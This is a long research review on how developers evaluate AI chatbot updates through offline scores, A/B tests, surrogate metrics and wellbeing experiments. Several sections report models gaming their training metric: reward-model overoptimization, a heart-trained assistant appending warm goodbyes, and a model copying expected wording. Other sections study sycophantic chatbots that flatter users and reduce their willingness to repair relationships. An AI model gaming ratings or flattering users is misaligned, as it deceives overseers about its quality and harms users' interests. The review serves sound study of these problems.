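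A score adjusted for whether the new model was in a higher, lower or equal tier got the direction right in all 22. The researchers had fixed the adjustment before these experiments began. In the next batch of 113 comparisons, it reduced wrong-direction calls from 31 to zero and raised F1, which combines the accuracy of the calls with the share of real effects found, from 34.3% to 81.1%. For models in the same tier, though, F1 rose only from 63.0% to 66.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues recommend using the adjusted score to decide which candidates to test first, and still rely on A/B tests for launch decisions.

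### Random audits after release

A team that uses Schultzberg's rule no longer runs A/B tests on the updates with the largest score gains, so it has no data to show whether those gains still benefit users.

Schultzberg simulated this for the support agent, with 150 candidate updates in each period. From the seventh period, score gains helped users only up to 2 points, and each further point lowered the resolution rate by 0.08 points. The team kept releasing about 19 updates per period, but 31% of them now failed to improve the resolution rate, three times the promised maximum. It still ran A/B tests on updates with middling scores, but monitoring those tests detected the change in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

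The remedy is to still run A/B tests on a random sample of the updates that qualify for release. When the team audited 40% of qualifying updates this way, it detected the change in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods, and then went back to testing every update. Harmful releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run. The sample has to be random because a sample of only the updates that worry someone would not represent the rest. The audits need not delay a release, since a company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

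### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline changes in published data from Upworthy, a media website that ran thousands of A/B tests of headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

After correction for noise, the R² was 0.023. The fitted rule required a gain of 134 points before release, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test instead of being released. Noise can't explain the weak relationship, because both effects were measured fairly precisely. A more likely reason is that clearer headlines don't necessarily get more clicks, since a vague headline may attract readers by withholding the point. The result therefore shows that the rule defaulted to testing when the evaluation predicted the outcome poorly,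 but it is only weak evidence about evaluations that match their outcome better.

However, a closer match doesn't remove the problem. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) used AI to predict readers' clicks on the Upworthy headlines. Without correction, the predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Flexible statistical models trained on past human results closed the gap, but a simple linear correction did not. Spotify's article about this work, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, describes the headlines as a nearly ideal case because the changes are short pieces of similar text and the outcome is a single click. It warns that the method becomes less reliable the more a new change differs from past ones, and an update that gives a chatbot a new personality could differ a great deal.

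### From use to wellbeing

An A/B test result can also be a poor measure of what users need. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which a better model loses an A/B test because users trust it with harder work. Both models write usable drafts of routine emails 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent. Users who get an excellent draft then ask for help with a difficult email. The new model succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on 30%. But because the new model receives eight times as many difficult requests in the second round, its overall success rate in that round is 72%, compared with 83% for the old model. A company that looked only at the overall rate would keep the worse model.

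Schultzberg lists engagement, revenue and resolution rate as typical outcomes. For a support agent, the resolution rate is close to what the customer wants. For a general chatbot, a company that claims to benefit its users also needs evidence that the effects of past updates on use predict their effects on wellbeing.

Two fairly strong relationships can combine into nothing. Let a be the correlation between effects on the score and effects on use, and b the correlation between effects on use and effects on wellbeing. The three correlations have to be consistent with one another, which limits the correlation between effects on the score and effects on wellbeing to the range

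ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.7, this is 0.49 ± 0.51, or anywhere from −0.02 to 1.

The correlation between updates' effects on the offline score and their effects on wellbeing can be zero or negative, even when both are positively correlated with effects on return rates. Suppose updates vary independently in how pleasant the replies are and how good the advice is. The offline score measures only pleasantness, wellbeing depends only on the advice, and the two qualities influence return rates equally. Effects on return rates then have a correlation of 0.71 with effects on the score and 0.71 with effects on wellbeing, but effects on the score and on wellbeing are uncorrelated.

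If the part of wellbeing that use does not predict is unrelated to the score, the overall correlation is the product of the two correlations, 0.49. Assuming bell curves centered on zero, about a third of the updates that improve the score would reduce wellbeing. A positive overall correlation is guaranteed only if a² + b² exceeds 1. The support agent's evaluation has an R² of 0.6, so the R² between use and wellbeing would have to be above 0.4. Two correlations of 0.85, each high by the German standard, guarantee an overall correlation of only about 0.45.

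Developers who ran an A/B test on every update would not need to predict use from the offline score, but they would still need to measure wellbeing.

As of December 2026, no company or research group appears to have published a set of past chatbot updates with measurements of users' wellbeing under each version. Without such data, nobody outside the companies can estimate b or a surrogate threshold effect for wellbeing. Meta's 489 comparisons show that a company can build a large record of updates, but they measured engagement. Anderson and colleagues write that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what a user did or helped with the original problem.

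The nearest published work, *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026), matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of the companion chatbot Character AI to the app version available at the time. Average ratings rose and fell from one version to the next, and some negative reviews mentioned loneliness, addiction or declining mental health. But the study did not follow individual users, reviewers are not typical users, and many complaints concerned advertisements, login failures or content filters. The study can therefore show which versions annoyed reviewers, but not which left users better or worse off.

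A company could collect the missing data, but it would take a large effort. Suppose the true effects of updates on a life satisfaction score have a standard deviation of 0.02, in units of the score's standard deviation across people. To measure each effect with a standard error of 0.02, the company would need about 5,000 respondents on the old version and 5,000 on the new one, or 2 million responses for 200 updates.

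ChatGPT has enough users for that, but not enough major updates. In 2025, OpenAI reported making five in a year. At that rate, 200 would take 40 years. The company could use its many small adjustments instead, but it would have to show that they belong to the same class as major updates.

### Training on the metric used for approval

A rise in ratings is useful evidence as long as it is a by-product of better replies. Once developers train a model to earn high ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data for GPT-4o, the model can also raise them through flattery or anything else raters like. Updates trained this way belong to a different class from earlier ones, so the old R² and release threshold do not apply to them.

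An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a good metric can fail under training. A model gives one of three replies to a prompt:

| Reply | How often the model gives it at first | True quality | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At first, the metric correlates strongly with true quality (about 0.88) because the model almost always gives reply A or B, and the metric ranks those correctly. But training to maximize the metric makes the model give reply C every time. This raises the average metric from 0.55 to 0.64 while lowering average quality from 0.74 to 0.40. Checking the metric against the original model's replies would have given little reason to expect this.

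In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues studied this effect, called reward-model overoptimization, using a fixed reward model in place of human raters. They trained other models to imitate its scores, then optimized a chatbot model against an imitation. The chatbot's score from the original reward model rose at first and later fell. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking similarly. The proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting model's behavior, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting model.

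Newer work connects the limit to the amount of data behind the metric. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained imitation reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Once K exceeds about log M, further training brings no more real improvement and may do damage. More data raises this limit only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases the achievable improvement by about 22%. These experiments define true quality as the larger model's score, so they show how training diverges from a rater's judgments, which may themselves diverge from users' wellbeing.

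In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which replies users would give a heart emoji. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant that had not been trained to earn hearts, the model's predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts in the live product. The team concluded that it could use the score, alongside checks of helpfulness and safety, to decide which updates to release.

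The researchers then trained the model to raise its predicted-heart score. When they gave this score the most weight, users left 28% more hearts in an A/B test, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much training also produced a model that kept ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so a warm goodbye may attract one regardless of how useful the conversation was. The score still correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but training had weakened the connection between hearts and satisfaction. A team that only compared predicted hearts with actual hearts would not notice this change.

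Training on an imperfect metric is not always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a metric that overstates every reply's quality by the same amount still ranks all replies correctly, so optimizing it is safe. Harm depends on whether the metric's errors favor behavior that training can increase. In a case the paper cites, a revised prompt raised a model's score for giving the right reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

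Choosing among many candidates by their scores on a metric has a similar effect to training on that metric. Schultzberg notes that teams may keep revising an update until it just meets the release threshold. The released updates then cluster near the threshold, where the risk of a wrong release is close to 10%, instead of the 5% average in the worked example.

Developers can reduce these problems by judging updates partly on measurements not used in training. Nie and colleagues trained Meta's social chatbots with one type of reward model and evaluated them with that model and one of a second type. But both types learned from the same kind of preference data, so they may share some errors. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller improvement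 than the last.

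## Online platform experiments that compared short-term and long-term effects

A company that releases an update because more test users came back this week assumes they will still be coming back in six months. Social networks, search engines and streaming services have tested this assumption for years, and it has proved fairly reliable. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a daylong workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts did not think that effects often change sign between the short and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates how often this happens, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper.

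### Evidence that early effects keep their direction

The public evidence mostly supports the experts' view. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Google has found that a short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to the direction of the long-run effect.

The size of an effect can change considerably over time. When Pinterest tested a type of notification badge, daily active users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On the internet radio service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Workshop participants said that when a social network changes its ranking of posts, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If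 the remaining gap keeps halving every month, the effect would reach only about 15% of its final size by the end of a seven-day test.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, covering 1,098 new versions. It tested whether the first 14 days of data would have led to the same launch decisions as 63 days. A version qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant. The 14-day and 63-day decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

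This figure sounds better than it is, because most versions did not qualify at either date. Of the versions that the two-week method would have launched, 79% also qualified after two months. The method would have found 65% of all the versions that qualified after two months. Together, the three percentages imply roughly these results for every 1,000 versions:

| | Qualified at 63 days | Did not qualify at 63 days |
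|---|---|---|
| Launch after 14 days | 62 | 17 |
| No launch after 14 days | 33 | 888 |

Launching nothing would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. The 14-day and 63-day results also agree partly because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

More reassuringly, none of the versions the method would have launched was significantly worse than the existing one at 63 days. Most of its errors were missed improvements, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for those by running about 53% more tests, which shorter tests would make possible. The calculation assumes that the gains from separate tests add up and that extra tests require few resources.

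### The surrogate index

Netflix's two-week method is a simple form of the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of a long-run outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the index in a 2019 working paper. According to *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026), Athey and her colleagues applied it to a California job training program, using people's employment and earnings soon after the program to estimate its long-term effect.

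The analyst starts with records of people whose long-run outcome Y is already known. From these, the analyst estimates

h(s, x) = average Y among people with early measurements s and background characteristics x

In a new experiment, nobody knows Y yet, so the analyst calculates h for each person and compares the groups:

estimated long-run effect = average h in the test group − average h in the control group

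At Netflix, the early measurements were the values of the outcome itself on each of the first 14 days, and h was a weighted sum of them.

The estimate is unbiased under these assumptions:

- The new experiment assigns people at random, and no unmeasured factor affects both the early measurements and the long-run outcome in the older records.
- The early measurements capture the treatment's entire long-run effect, which is Prentice's condition of full mediation.
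- The relationship in the older records also holds for the people and the treatment in the new experiment.

An invented example shows how the assumption about unmeasured factors can fail. Suppose past users who visited a site on one extra day in their first week also visited on 15 extra days over six months. If an update leads users to visit on 0.1 more days in the first week, on average, the index predicts 1.5 extra days over six months. But people with more free time visit more often in both periods, and an update doesn't give anyone free time, so the real gain could be much smaller.

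Full mediation is especially doubtful for a permanent change to a product. A training program ends, and its later effects may well result from the job someone finds soon afterward, but users of a new chatbot model keep talking to it. If they tire of its manner in the third month, their behavior in the first week did not mediate that effect. Sigerson and colleagues make the general point that a permanent change violates the classical assumption, although an analyst can sometimes use other assumptions instead.

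These problems appeared in a 21-month experiment at Pandora, where researchers compared the true effects of advertising with estimates from methods that use ordinary records instead of random assignment. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Yet an index built from ordinary records can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to the right decision. Two organizations at the workshop said that results from their indices, which were built this way, correlated strongly with long-term effects in A/B tests.

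Many practitioners prefer to simply use the short-run effect on the metric they care about, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Workshop participants found this method hard to beat, and it is easier to explain to managers. Learning a more elaborate index from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many suitable ones. Netflix is an exception. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company used 123 past tests to show that a new combination of short-term metrics would have led to better launch decisions than its previous metric, and it has since calculated this combination for 257 tests.

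The simple approach is known to work poorly in some cases, including rare events (such as travel bookings), new products, and radical changes to existing products. A new model behind a chatbot could count as a radical change, since it can alter every reply. The approach also fails if teams start trying to raise the metric itself. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a correlation between use on day 7 and use on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict use on day 60 well.

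### Effects that changed sign

The experts named a few areas where reversals are more common. One is games that press players to spend money, which raises revenue until the players leave. Others are certain pricing experiments and changes to the quality or relevance of what users see, which matter most for chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues list the following cases, some of which come from an earlier workshop report by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

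| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality filters for a random group of users, including those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements | views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | time spent fell | time spent above the control group's after one year |
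| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | watch time recovered and passed the holdout group's after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | users put more effort into refining their searches | users gradually came back less often |

In the Bing case, people searched more because worse service made it harder to finish the same task, and they lost confidence in the search engine only gradually. Facebook's data scientists gave a similar reason for their notification result in a post quoted by the blog entry *Analytics at Meta* (2023). They had suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the experiment going for a year. Usage gradually rose again, but people's behavior took a long time to change.

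The evidence for some of these cases is thin. The one-month figure for Facebook's filters comes from a leaked internal document, and the two-year result comes from a book published in 2023. The YouTube figures come from a quotation in another book. The reported early effects were also small, at half a percent or less. Still, the cases come from three companies, and the proposed explanation in each is that users take time to notice a change in quality.

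In two of the cases, the short-term metric made a good change look bad. A company that judged by the first few weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications and recommending more tabloid videos. Such mistakes are probably more common than the public record suggests, because abandoned changes, like abandoned drugs, are seldom studied further. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams tend to end experiments early when the results look clearly bad, which leaves little long-run data on changes that started badly. They also acknowledge that systematic, public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce. The claim that reversals are rare therefore rests largely on the experience of people who work at these companies.

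### Whether a sycophantic update would reverse too

Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop about recommendation systems, attributes clickbait to the difference between what users value and what they click on. Sycophancy creates a similar difference between how much a user likes a reply and how much the reply is worth. If users gradually learn that a chatbot praises everything, they may trust and use it less, as happened with Bing's search results. A sycophantic update that did well in a one-week test would then do badly in a one-year test.

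This inference from news feeds, notifications and search results to chatbots could be wrong. The quick complaints about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggest that some users notice flattery and dislike it. But while readers can recognize a clickbait headline as soon as they open the article, someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to quit a job may not learn for months that this was a mistake, and may never connect it with the chatbot. Other users may know they are being flattered and come back because they enjoy it. Their use would stay high, so even a two-year experiment would make the update look good.

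A longer A/B test would help detect sycophancy if users eventually recognize the flattery and leave. If they stay, the company can discover the problem only by testing the replies for sycophancy or measuring how users are doing. The experts considered reversals rare, but that is little reassurance about an update suspected of sycophancy, because such an update probably belongs with the changes in quality that they treated as exceptions.

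### Experiments that measured wellbeing

Nearly all the outcomes so far measure use or revenue. Some companies have also asked about wellbeing, usually with no clear result. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed meant to encourage what the company called meaningful social interactions. General wellbeing did not differ between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes on posts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect general wellbeing.

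Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 39,000 for an effect of 0.02. Facebook's survey was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 if the two groups were similar in size, so its null result is fairly informative, unlike those of many smaller experiments.

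The same experts found it more useful to ask narrower questions about specific recent experiences, such as bullying or unwanted contact, because ranking changes often affect whether people report them. A chatbot equivalent might be to ask users whether they regret following a piece of advice.

Experiments that took the product away have shown clearer effects on wellbeing. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This group spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their subjective wellbeing improved, but they knew less about the news.

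After the experiment, the participants who had deactivated their accounts used Facebook less and valued it less than the others did. Economists often estimate the benefit of a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. These estimates may overstate the benefit if people value the product less after a few weeks without it. This is a problem for preference metrics as well as engagement metrics, because users' judgment changed after they tried going without Facebook.

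Two of the same researchers, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, helped lead a much larger experiment with Meta before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

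| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| p-value considered alone | below 0.01 | 0.016 |
| After adjusting for the study's many other outcomes | still below 0.01 | 0.14 |

The Instagram result did not meet the standard the researchers set in advance. Both effects are small compared with those of psychological interventions, which improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average. In exploratory analyses, the benefit appeared larger for people over 35 on Facebook and for women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram.

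For these users, less use of a popular product went with slightly better moods. A company that treated use as a measure of wellbeing would have predicted the opposite. But the participants knew they were in an experiment, and all of them were willing to give up their accounts for $25 a week, so they may have valued the platforms less than other users do. Mood is also only part of wellbeing. On an objective list theory that includes knowledge, the loss of news knowledge in the 2018 experiment would count against deactivation. Removing a product is also very different from updating it. When people left Instagram, all the time they saved went to other apps, so the result mainly compares Instagram with those apps.

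The study also gives companies a reason not to rely on comparisons between heavy and light users. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. A company that found its most active users were also its happiest would therefore have learned little about how an update affects activity or happiness.

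A newer experiment is closer to an update because it changed what people saw without taking the product away. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants install a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives that, for example, promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election.

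Overall, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, but people with the alternative feeds reported slightly worse recent experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations.

People spent more time on X while their reported experiences of social media got a little worse and their wellbeing showed no detectable change. The effects were small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media mainly on their phones. Even so, nothing in the experiment suggests that any one of these measures could substitute for the others. For example, the feed with added news was among the best at reducing hostility but among the worst for users' reported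 experiences.

There are too few experiments of this kind to estimate a trial-level association between use and wellbeing, even for social media. Deactivating an account, hiding likes and reordering a feed are also such different treatments that combining their results would make little sense.

### Experiments on what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what people engage with to what they say they want to see. They audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten posts that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

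Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political posts also expressed much more anger and made readers angrier. A company that looked only at the average rating would have seen a small improvement and missed the lower ratings for political posts. An average rating could similarly hide a problem with a general chatbot if an update improved its answers about spreadsheets but made its relationship advice worse.

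Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the posts that each user had said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, so asking users what they wanted corrected some of the faults of relying on their clicks. However, most of the reduction came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The simulation had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, and a real platform with more might find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome. But the result illustrates a risk for chatbots too. If users prefer to hear that they are right, a company that asks them which replies they want, instead of measuring how often they return, may still end up with a sycophantic model.

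## Studies of chatbot users that measured preference, use or wellbeing

In several recent experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and asked them not only what they thought of the replies but also, for example, how lonely they felt or whether they wanted to make up after a quarrel. The experiments lasted between one conversation and four weeks, so they don't establish long-run effects. But they come closer than the platform experiments to showing whether the version people like better also leaves them better off.

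### Replies that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants read a quarrel adapted from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault, and imagined being the person the voters had blamed. Each then read a reply that either defended this person's actions or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight rounds.

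The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues report, for two of the experiments, that participants also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

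People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to make amends. In the imagined quarrels this was probably a change for the worse, since most outsiders thought an apology was due. The live experiment is harder to judge, because no independent judge decided who was at fault, and a participant who was in the right had less reason to apologize. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and a stated intention to return after a single conversation. The experiments did not measure wellbeing or follow what happened to the relationships.

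In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Without a neutral model for comparison, they could not tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do some harm. An ordinary model already tended to agree with users, so they made the neutral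 version by using a second pass to remove validating language from its replies.

People who used the sycophantic model found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood than people who used the neutral model. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in general mood.

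The result on social satisfaction needs replication. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed it in advance as an exploratory outcome, and the sycophantic model had no significant effect on several of their main outcomes, including intellectual humility and how well people felt others understood them. It did affect the remaining main outcome, where people would turn for advice, by narrowing the gap between their inclination to consult the AI and to consult friends and family.

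In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions without knowing which was which, then picked one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that ran this as a side-by-side preference test would have had a clear reason to release the sycophantic version.

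The neutral comparison also raises some doubt about how much of the earlier effects came from flattery. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral model. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so both results can be right. Still, some of the large effects in the table may have occurred because a critical model persuaded people to give up their position. This matters for release decisions because an update is more likely to make an agreeable model somewhat more agreeable than to replace a critical model with a sycophantic one.

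### Warmth and novelty

A chatbot can also appeal to people by behaving like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed the model's behavior by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal calculations. Adding more of it made the model joke, express simulated emotion and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers varied the amount to create five versions, from very cold to very warm.

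| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable (0 to 100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful (0 to 100) | no significant difference (+0.2) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
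| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People liked the warm versions more, but after a month they were neither better nor worse off than people who used the cold ones. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects on emotional health, but not effects as small as those of typical changes to social media feeds. An ordinary model update might have effects of that size.

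The trial also shows that a short A/B test would have correctly identified the warm versions as more engaging but exaggerated their lead. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warmth lost its appeal and partly because people came to like the cold versions more. If the gap closed at a steady rate, a test of five weekdays would have found an average advantage of about 10 points.

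Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, and estimated that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them. This pattern comes from questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction. But if it occurs in real products, ratings could fall while return rates do not, and a company that looked only at return rates would miss the decline. The trial could not test this directly, because participants had agreed to a fixed schedule of conversations.

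The most appealing version was moderately warm, and people liked the warmest one less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the most appealing version. An update that made such a model somewhat warmer would therefore probably do well on preference metrics, regardless of its other effects.

Repeated use itself changes how people see a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. The model remembered earlier conversations for one group, had a summary of a long personal questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for a third. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on how many days they had used it than on personalization. A company that added memory to its chatbot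 and then saw users grow closer to it over a week might wrongly credit the new feature. An A/B test avoids this mistake because both groups get the same exposure.

### Advice, voices and the time people spend

Users may act on a chatbot's advice because it is good or merely because it is persuasive. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. More than 60% did so even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse.

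The advice brought no detectable benefit over talking about hobbies. On a score combining several questionnaires, the advice groups were 0.09 units lower immediately after the conversation. At the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice said it had made them feel better, but people who followed suggestions about hobbies said so just as often. Anyone surveying satisfied users without a comparison group would have attributed the reported improvement to the advice.

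Both groups were back near their starting level of wellbeing after a few weeks. The hobby group also used a chatbot, so the trial does not show how either group would have fared without one. One 20-minute conversation is also little exposure compared with months of regular use.

Personalizing the advice in this trial increased advice-following and slightly improved wellbeing. Giving the model information about the participant, such as questionnaire answers about the problem, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At the follow-up, wellbeing was 0.05 units higher in the personalized groups than in the groups with impersonal advice (interval 0.01 to 0.08). Luettgau and colleagues think personalization probably offset the low mood that comes from discussing one's problems, since even the personalized groups were no better off than the hobby group.

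In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot most, at 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text.

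In the March 2025 analysis, people with the engaging voice used the chatbot most and also had slightly better wellbeing than people with text. They scored 0.03 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale (about 0.04 standard deviations) and 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on the chatbot.

However, these figures compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, and the voice affected how much time they spent. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was using the text version more than most, while someone who spoke for six minutes was an average user of the engaging voice, so the two may have differed from the start. Comparing patients with equal surrogate values in a drug trial creates the same problem. Adjusting for time also removes any effect the voice had by keeping people talking, which is the effect a company would most need to know about.

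In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused either change.

### Trials that compared a chatbot with something else

Some experiments compare using a chatbot with not using one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

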